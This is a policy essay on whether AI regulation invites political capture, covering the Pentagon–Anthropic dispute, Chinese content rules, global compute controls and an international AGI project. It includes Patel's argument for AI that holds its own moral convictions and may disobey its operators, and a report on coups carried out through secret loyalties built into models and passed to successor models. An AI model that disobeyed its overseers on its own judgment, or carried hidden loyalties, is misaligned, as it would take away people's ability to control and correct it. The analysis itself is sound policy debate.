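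OpenAI is a rough comparison. Its contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), yet the Pentagon has not designated OpenAI a risk. The contracts may differ in important details, such as who decides whether a use is forbidden, but the contrast still supports Lin's view that the limits alone did not provoke the punishment. The boycott was probably political capture, or at least a serious attempt at it. The narrower FASCSA ban is harder to judge, because the Pentagon also had a practical reason for it.

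People draw opposite lessons about regulation from this. One is that if officials could do so much with a procurement law, they could do more with a licensing law. Anthropic lost military business but could still sell Claude to everyone else, whereas a licensing agency could have taken its models off the market. The government came close to doing that in June, when its export-control order led Anthropic to take two new models offline for almost three weeks.

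However, the United States had no AI regulator during the dispute, so leaving AI unregulated did not protect Anthropic. A narrowly written statute did. Section 3252 refers to an adversary and requires officials to consider less intrusive measures first, and Lin relied on such limits when she ruled against the Pentagon. FASCSA defines risk more broadly, which gave the government a better chance of winning. The dispute is so better evidence against loosely worded powers than against AI regulation in general.

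Court protection was also slow and incomplete. A court suspended the broadest measures against Anthropic within a month, but the other designation has been in force for nine months. A company with less money might have given in. The dispute also frightened contractors who had no part in it. In April one industry source told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that contractors feared losing work over past public positions rather than poor performance, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

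### Dwarkesh Patel's case against an AI regulator

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a general conclusion from the dispute in an essay of March 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He would have refused Anthropic's terms himself if he had been defence secretary, but he objects to the attempt to destroy its business. He also accepts that safety measures can put a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals adopt them too. But he thinks the usual remedy, a regulator for AI, is too dangerous:

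1. AI will do most of the work in business, government and the armed forces, and people will get much of their information and advice through it. Control over AI will therefore bring control over society.
2. AI regulation would rest on vague terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk".
3. A future leader may want to abuse those terms.
4. The usual checks on such a leader may fail.
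5. Creating a regulator with these powers would therefore be reckless.

Patel gives examples of how officials might abuse regulation. They could call a model manipulative because it told users that the president's tariffs were a mistake. They could also declare that a model poses an "autonomy risk" because it disobeys people when it refuses to help prosecute political enemies.

**Will AI underlie most work and government?** Patel predicts that AI will make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years but gives no supporting calculation. His argument would still work with a much lower figure. But AI's importance also makes accidents and private control of it more dangerous. If a few executives decide how most of the workforce behaves, citizens may want the government to have some power over them. Patel replies that neither companies nor governments are fit to be in charge, and he expects many developers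 to compete. He would no longer accept private control if a single company could build robot armies and gain a lead that nobody else could overcome. His conclusion therefore depends partly on the assumption that recursive self-improvement won't give one developer such a lead.

Legislators can define terms like "catastrophic risk" precisely. California's SB 53 limits it to certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, and only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An official could hardly apply that definition to a chatbot's opinion of tariffs. Patel's worry about vague terms is much more convincing for "mass persuasion", because a regulator who polices persuasion has to judge speech. Even with a precise definition, someone has to decide how likely the harm is,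 and an official who wanted to block a particular model could exaggerate the probability.

The Anthropic dispute makes it easy to believe that a leader would want to abuse an AI regulator's powers. Politicians can also misuse tax authorities and broadcasting regulators, yet democracies choose to keep them. A new regulator should therefore be judged by how much it would add to the powers a leader already has. Patel himself lists many of these. A president can obstruct permits for the power plants that data centres need, start antitrust cases, or quietly pressure the companies that supply a developer with chips and money. He replies that an AI regulator would be aimed directly at the thing a government will most want to control. This is a fair point about licensing, but a weak one about a law that only requires companies to publish safety reports.

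**Would the checks fail?** Patel recalls that the National Security Agency collected nearly all American phone records for years under a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency argued that all of them were relevant because some might be useful later, and a secret court approved the collection. Public checks worked only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence. An appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

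AI could also weaken a practical check on political control, which is that governments have never had enough staff to watch everyone. Patel estimates that AI could process one image every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same processing would cost about $3 million in 2030. The government would also need access to the cameras, most of which it doesn't own, and prices may not keep falling so quickly.

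The other check is that people sometimes refuse orders. In 1972 the Nixon White House gave IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe instead. An AI system trained to obey might have started the investigations. Patel therefore wants AI to have firm moral convictions of its own, and doesn't want the government to choose them. His critics can object that such an AI may also disobey its operators when its moral judgment is wrong.

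But these threats would exist even without an AI regulator. Patel himself points out that a government that cannot get help from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI can wait a year or so and use an open-weight model. Citizens would need laws against government surveillance whether or not anyone regulated frontier developers.

Patel proposes such laws, along with bans on specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a human carried them out. This approach would give officials much less control over how developers design models. But it is poorly suited to accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which no person chose to launch, and it does not address the race between developers. Patel concedes that regulation could help with coordination and that some of it is inevitable, but says he does not know how to design a regulator that a government would not be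 tempted to abuse.

### Dean Ball on how a regulator drifts

A regulator might become political even if no one wants to be a despot. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argued this in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, when California was considering SB 1047, an AI bill. He criticizes regulating AI models, as opposed to regulating what people do with them. He assumes that over 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the income of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups will put political pressure on regulators.

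Ball imagines an agency set up to prevent catastrophes:

1. No catastrophe happens for some years. The staff have little to do, but want to prove that their agency is worth its budget.
2. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and public schools begin to lose pupils and jobs.
3. Teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature ask whether the AI is biased or follows the curriculum. The agency has no authority over schools, but it supervises the same general-purpose models that the parents use.
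4. The agency looks again at the safety documents it has received. The law asks developers for "reasonable" assurance that a model is safe, and experts disagree about what that means, so officials can easily find fault. They demand internal records or encourage a lawsuit.
5. Grateful legislators give the agency more staff and broader powers.

The agency proposed in SB 1047 would mainly have received paperwork. It could not have approved or rejected models, though it could have changed the compute threshold at which modified versions of large models came under the law. Ball thinks even these modest powers could grow. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a new cabinet department with far more power from the start.

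Each official in this story might believe they were protecting children, so the early steps look more like honest overreach than political capture. The overreach becomes capture once officials knowingly use a safety law to protect an ally from competition. Professions and industries that AI disrupts would also benefit from this protection, so they have a reason to support AI regulation even if they have no interest in catastrophic risk.

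California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can test Ball's prediction on the agency he had in mind. The state's later rules have already expanded. SB 53 began as a disclosure law, and within a year California had added a register of auditors and was considering an emergency "kill switch". But the expansion followed the Hugging Face attack, the kind of danger the law was about. Ball predicted that the agency would drift because it had too little to do, whereas the incidents of 2026 would have given it plenty of work.

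A reader of Ball's essay also objected that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will create one in a panic, and its powers may be worse. A modest law passed in calmer times might prevent that. The reader accepts Ball's view of political incentives but draws the opposite conclusion.

### China's content rules

Chinese law openly provides for political control of AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

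A technical standard from 2024 turned these aims into tests. It lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects and can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

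These rules clearly meet the part of the definition about controlling society. The word "capture" fits less well because it implies that officials diverted the rules from another purpose, and political control was one of the rules' stated purposes from the start. The system's design is a warning for democracies because a single approval process covers both fraud and dissent. Once regulators have a standard way to test a model's outputs, they can forbid another topic by adding a few questions to the test.

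The rules also show that a government could impose strict political censorship on AI without slowing a fast, dangerous race. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a more capable system without passing these tests. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier while complying with the rules.

### The order against "woke AI"

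In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

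An ordinary reason for such an order is that the government needs accurate tools. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, and it lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing information such as the standing instructions they give a model.

But its idea of neutrality is one-sided. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and lists related ideas such as systemic racism, but it names no dogma of the right. An official could apply the principle strictly to a company the president dislikes and leniently to a friendly one. Since developers usually adapt one underlying model for many customers, a change made to please federal buyers might also reach their other customers.

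On its own, the order is a weak example of political capture, because it governs what the government buys and a developer that rejects the terms can still sell to everyone else. The Anthropic dispute began similarly, with Hegseth's instruction in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. It became far more serious when officials tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. A future administration could do the same to a developer whose model it considered politically biased in either direction.

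### Does supporting oversight mean accepting its abuse?

During the Anthropic dispute, the investor Marc Andreessen accused supporters of AI regulation of hypocrisy for opposing the government control of AI they had once wanted. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who has long called for more oversight, replied that people can support a power without supporting every use of it. For example, someone who wants a fire chief to be able to close streets for public safety is not a hypocrite for objecting when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through.

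Wiblin also answered two other criticisms. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued that no government would tolerate a private company with technology as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Anthropic was naive to resist. Wiblin thinks Thompson may be right about how governments behave, but that this does not justify their behavior. Thompson's argument also explains this case badly. A government that feared private superweapons would regulate the whole industry, but this one singled out Anthropic over a contract. OpenAI and xAI offered the government looser terms, but that would not make them less dangerous.

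Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, called it undemocratic for executives to limit what an elected government's military may do. He pointed out that even a rule against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian. Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to choose another supplier, but argues that a democracy has to let people decline work they consider wrong without facing ruin. He adds that in one poll, Americans were almost twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants.

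Wiblin recorded his reply on 25 March, the day before Lin's first ruling, and thought a victory for Anthropic could protect the whole industry from economic coercion. The D.C. Circuit's decision has made that outcome much less certain.

His analogy rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not show that creating the power is wise. A city can give its fire chief the power to close streets because the closures are temporary, residents can see whether there is a fire, and other officials can dismiss a corrupt chief. With frontier AI, the evidence of danger may be secret or disputed among experts, and a company can lose its market while it waits for a court to rule. Patel and Wiblin both oppose what the Pentagon did, but they disagree about whether anyone can design an AI regulator whose abuses the public would notice and be able to stop.

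## Whether a worldwide control regime could become permanent

If a national regulator abuses its powers, developers can move to another country, critics can flee, and foreign rivals can build what the regulator forbids. A worldwide regime would weaken all of these checks. No rival state would remain outside it, and people could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* says of world government in general. An AI regime would also control chips that hospitals, banks and armies everywhere use, so it could punish a country that disobeyed by cutting off its supply.

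The worst result would be lock-in, a distribution of power so secure that ordinary politics can no longer reverse it. The term does not cover a bad law that the next parliament can repeal, or a dictatorship that a neighbour could defeat or a successor could reform.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for worldwide control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

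Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, whereas a real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed researchers would guess the reason, and sooner or later someone would publish it. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would set off such a bomb whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

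Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world closes two gaps. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group from causing it, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

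He illustrates how the first gap might be closed by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Closing the second gap would require a global institution that could impose its decisions on any state.

For now, frontier AI mostly involves the second gap, in global governance. Only a few companies and states can build it, and their incentives push them to hurry. Bostrom doubts that mass surveillance would help much with such problems, and notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control at home. His argument therefore supports an agreement between governments more than it supports mass surveillance. That would change if compute requirements fell enough for a small group to train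 a dangerous system.

Bostrom also warns of dangers in his own remedy. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. A surveillance system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody had switched it on. He still sees a case for building one early, because a disaster could come with only hours or days of warning, and a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it could operate, but he gives no overall verdict.

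The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also thinks reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy, just as "bad cases make bad law".

### Caplan on why totalitarian states ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian states of the twentieth century fell because such states cannot last or because they were unlucky.

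He thinks these regimes were mostly unlucky. Nazi Germany had no serious opposition at home and fell only because it lost a war it had chosen to fight. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while millions starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his own reforms.

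The successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to prevent that comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But it then falls behind in technology, and eventually its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. A joint American and Chinese regime would therefore be most dangerous if both countries had become dictatorships.

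Caplan is less worried about better surveillance, because past regimes kept people in fear without it. The threat to them came from secret sceptics who rose to the top. He worries more that new technology could keep a dictator alive indefinitely or expose such sceptics, for example through brain scans. AI might also expose them by searching officials' messages and behaviour for signs of doubt.

Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left.

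We can infer little from these figures about the effect of a treaty. A totalitarian conqueror would also reduce the number of countries to one, so part of the difference may reflect the danger of conquest rather than of peaceful union. An AI treaty would leave the number of countries unchanged, so on a literal reading the lowest figure applies. But Caplan also fears that a global agency could gradually become a government. His example is an environmental agency that has to direct much of its members' economic policy to do its job. An agency in charge of the world's AI chips could grow in the same way.

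He repeated his warning in a post for Econlib (2008), arguing that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be creating a greater threat. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks few problems have turned out as intolerable as they seemed at the time.

In a footnote, Caplan finds it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world, because modern communications would let others catch up too soon. The short American lead over China fits his view so far, though recursive self-improvement could change that. A treaty that stopped everyone else from catching up would also remove the protection he relies on.

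### Whoever controls the chips

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* applies this worry to AI. Its target is the common claim that slowing AI greatly reduces the risk of extinction and costs only a short delay. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some proposals for slowing AI require strict control of the world's compute.
2. Whoever runs these controls will have great power, because the controls are severe and because the resource is so important.
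3. Democracy is weakening in many places, which makes it more likely that political leaders would use this power to make their own rule permanent.
4. A permanent authoritarian society could contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future at all.
5. Such controls may therefore add as much risk as they remove, or more.

The essay's author thinks the added risk is probably much greater, but offers no estimate.

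Supporters of controls often point out that the world already restricts uranium. The essay argues that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without checking what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have about as many uses as other computer chips, so inspectors would have to check what people do with them. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

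Some checks would tell inspectors less than this argument suggests. Limits on the cables between chips, for example, do not require inspectors to read anyone's code. But they would also block large, harmless training runs, and they would not reveal dangerous research on small clusters. The argument is therefore much stronger against the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues than against a chip register. The essay accepts some export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

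The third step is the weakest. Control of compute could certainly help a ruler stay in power, but the essay does not explain why nobody could remove that ruler later. Caplan's argument could explain this, but only if the same kind of rule covered the whole world.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a related case against licensing the developers of frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety will keep the full model inside a few organisations and let everyone else use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

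The insiders can modify the full model and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows. People who want power will then seek jobs in the insiders' organisations, or in the government departments that supervise them. The licensing board would decide who may build the technology, which would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard thinks this arrangement would be very hard to undo once some people were profiting from it. He cites leaded petrol, which was so profitable that less harmful alternatives came only after legislators intervened.

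Howard also argues that the controls would fail. Thieves could copy a model's weights, and volunteers could train new models together on their gaming computers. If he is right about this, the licence holders could not keep their monopoly for long. He expects the leaks to benefit criminals, governments and rich companies more than ordinary citizens. That would be bad, but it would leave many competing powers instead of a single permanent one.

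Howard would prefer to regulate risky uses of AI and require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure because, he argues, a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so rules on customers' uses would have come too late. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. After the events of 2026, few people in the field would defend that figure.

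### A single international project

Some proposals go further than licensing and would put all frontier development into one organisation. The research group Forethought tentatively favours a version it details in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would ban all other frontier training on their territory.

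Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its AI and a share of its equity if they also stopped training frontier models. The members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

If everyone complied, the race would be over. The project could stop for several months at a dangerous point without fear that a competitor would overtake it. But China would not be a founding member, and Forethought admits that leaving it out could lead to racing or conflict. To get well ahead of any outsider, the project would also train models with perhaps three to ten times as much compute as developers would otherwise use, which could speed up AI development at first.

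A project could also end competition without a formal ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project could buy so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Even a partnership among allies would reduce the number of leading developers "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

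Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the count excluded those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two-thirds, and would need only the consent of five other founders to make a major decision.

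Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and the typical member would restrain one who did. If each of the nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1%. The argument is good when decisions need broad consent, but when the United States can decide alone, the risk that the decision rests with a would-be dictator is still 10%.

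The plan therefore includes physical checks. The United States would host only half of the data centres, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. These measures would work best before a model went into use. Once it was running, a government that seized a data centre might be able to disable the switch and keep a working copy.

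Forethought counts concentration of power among its main doubts about the plan. Rendall and colleagues write that no authority stands above states today, but a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could put itself at the top of a hierarchy. An international project might gain the same advantage. Finke notes that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member, and thinks most states would hesitate to create one for that reason.

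Slowing AI development does not require giving one organisation a monopoly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would verify each other's compliance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one aim as "keeping the whole thing reversible". Inspectors would have more developers to watch, but no single organisation would have the only advanced AI.

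### From powerful to permanent

Existing arms-control bodies have not become governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades, yet it still depends on its members for money and enforcement. The table compares its position with two possible AI regimes:

| What limits the nuclear agency | An AI inspection treaty | A single AI project |
|---|---|---|
| It has no army or taxes | Also true | True at first, but its AI could earn money and do military work |
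| It controls a material with few uses | Not true, because chips have many uses | Not true |
| It inspects what others own | Mostly true | Not true, because it owns the most capable AI |
| Strong members can leave | True if they keep their chips and researchers | Less true, because members have stopped training their own models |

The last limit has mattered a great deal in practice. Finke's survey of treaties shows how often powerful countries leave them. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, before the treaty expired. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Members also ignore rules without leaving. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris agreement had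 submitted the climate plans due that February.

This record suggests that an AI treaty is more likely to collapse than to become a tyranny. But these agreements were easy to leave or ignore partly because they had little power over their strongest members, and an AI treaty that weak might not stop a race. Finke mentions stronger designs in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding the keys. The nuclear agency cannot switch off its members' power stations in a similar way.

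A milder kind of entrenchment has already happened under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose list of five recognised nuclear powers has never changed. The draft AI treaty could be just as hard for smaller countries to change, because the United States and China would have vetoes on its council.

Treaty law could also make it harder to leave. A country usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the other parties agree. If the parties followed Finke's advice and omitted the clause once no outsider could build frontier AI, members would lose the legal right to leave when Caplan would consider it most valuable. The United States or China could still leave in practice, but a small country that depended on the regime's chips probably could not.

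Technical progress would make a worldwide control regime harder to sustain. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that developers need, as Rendall and colleagues expect, the regime would gradually lose control unless it widened its inspections. As it widened them, its inspectors would begin to resemble the officers who monitor people through Bostrom's freedom tags.

A single project would be less vulnerable to this, because its AI could help it find and stop challengers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a more reassuring precedent, though an imperfect one. Countries founded Intelsat in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite network. It later lost business to competitors and became a private company in 2001. Those competitors were free to launch their own satellites, whereas the members of the AI project would have banned rival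 frontier models.

Forethought would make the project's founding treaty temporary. The members would have to agree on a lasting arrangement within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This deadline would protect them only if they could still bargain when it arrived. A country could threaten to leave if it had kept its own chips and researchers, but otherwise it might have to accept whatever terms the United States proposed.

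## Weighing catastrophe against abuse of power

The dangers of a control regime should be weighed against the dangers of not having one. Without one, the race between companies and between states would probably continue. That could end in catastrophe, but it could also leave a few people with more power than any regulator would have.

### How an unregulated race can concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) predicts that the number of frontier developers will probably shrink, whereas opponents of regulation often expect competition to keep power spread out. Training keeps getting more expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, and industries with such costs tend towards monopoly. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a small lead into a huge one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth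 of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A four-month lead would in that case equal the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a far weaker model that OpenAI released about three years earlier. The leader could use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage its rivals or lobby for limits on them.

Recent history is evidence against concentration. Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. They give this less weight than the reasons for expecting concentration, but that forecast depends heavily on how fast AI research speeds up once AI does the research.

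A race could also favour one state. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI may let authoritarian rulers carry out surveillance and repression without relying on people. The company worries most about China, and wants tighter chip controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is not neutral, since it would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but Patel makes much the same point about democratic governments' reliance on people.

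The same change could make coups easier in democracies. A president or general who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to go along, and some will refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways around this. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone. A chief executive could have a company's AI researchers build secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which would eventually run weapons. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. Whoever seized power could then replace even their own supporters with AI, which might make their rule permanent.

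These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields. They are also an argument against some kinds of regulation. In one of the report's illustrative stories, the US government puts all frontier development into a single project, and the project's director uses its AI to overthrow the president. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require audits for secret loyalties, but to avoid centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

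In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. China's government came first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include the last group as the head of an AI company. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control the models and could use them to manipulate millions of users. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, can handle this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* also quotes his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

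Removing rules is therefore not a safe default. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can become secure by dismantling safety oversight to dominate AI. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules.

### A break-even test

Suppose a regime would make catastrophe less likely but lasting tyranny, the kind that amounts to lock-in, more likely. It is worth having if:

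fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × loss from lasting tyranny

Suppose a regulatory regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of tyranny from 3% to 5%. Catastrophe becomes four percentage points less likely and tyranny two points more likely, so the regime is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than twice as bad as catastrophe.

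The 3% is the risk of tyranny from the unregulated race. Someone who ignored it would attribute all five points of tyranny risk to the regime, and would conclude that the regime is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than 0.8 times as bad as catastrophe. If a regime also reduced the risk of tyranny, for instance by exposing a plot inside an AI company, it would pass the test however bad each outcome is.

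Now suppose the initial chance of catastrophe is much higher, and the same regime cuts it from 80% to 40%. The regime is then worth adopting unless tyranny is at least 20 times as bad as catastrophe. The table also includes a stricter regime, which removes four-fifths of the risk of catastrophe but raises the risk of tyranny by ten percentage points. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Regime pays if tyranny is less than |
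|---|---|---|---|
| **Milder regime, low estimate** | 10% → 6% | 3% → 5% | 2 times as bad |
| **Milder regime, high estimate** | 80% → 40% | 3% → 5% | 20 times as bad |
| **Stricter regime, low estimate** | 10% → 2% | 3% → 13% | 0.8 times as bad |
| **Stricter regime, high estimate** | 80% → 16% | 3% → 13% | 6.4 times as bad |

People with the same values can still disagree about how strictly to regulate AI if they estimate the risk of catastrophe differently. If two people consider tyranny exactly as bad as catastrophe, but one starts from a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other from an 80% chance, both would support the milder regime and only the second would support the stricter one.

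### The dispute over "AI Regulation is Unsafe"

In an online argument over this trade-off in April 2024, *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) accepted that AI companies may put the world at risk but denied that this justifies more government control. It argued that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election, but have strong reasons to build military AI and protect well-organised groups. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build bombs, and Tabarrok expects AI regulation to similarly slow useful work and leave the most dangerous uses to the state.

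He adds that even successful campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s that now obstruct clean energy. By his account, the National Environmental Policy Act has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters of regulation know all this but think "we have to try, because worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Another reader wrote that many people on the forum thought the situation was desperate enough to gamble on any change, though he was not one of them.

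Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to this kind of reasoning. He wrote that people who put the chance of doom at 10% used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but that the rules the more pessimistic group considers sufficient could themselves cause a disaster. The rules might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might be worse than companies at making AI behave as intended. If Ngo is right about the second danger, a regulatory regime could fail the test even if no one abused its powers, because the chance of catastrophe would not fall. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* also warns that heavy regulation could make extinction more likely.

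Kokotajlo shared some of these worries. He considered regulatory capture likely, and feared a "selective pause" that spared the large companies that most needed to stop. His minimum proposal was to make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. At the other extreme, he would have put all AGI research into one United Nations project, which would again raise the dangers of a single international project.

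The participants also disagreed about how bad each outcome would be. One preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, and thought that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai, who arguably had lived under it, answered that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely. He supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent that.

Matthew Barnett pointed out that the test omits the people who would die during a pause. About 0.7% of people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them, so a one-year pause would have to improve humanity's chances by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. He was unsure that it would. Kokotajlo accepted the figure but expected a pause just before AGI to improve the chances by more than ten percentage points. He also guessed that a one-year pause would have about half the benefit of a ten-year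 pause. The 0.7% is a high estimate of the lives lost to a one-year pause, because even very capable AI would not end all deaths at once.

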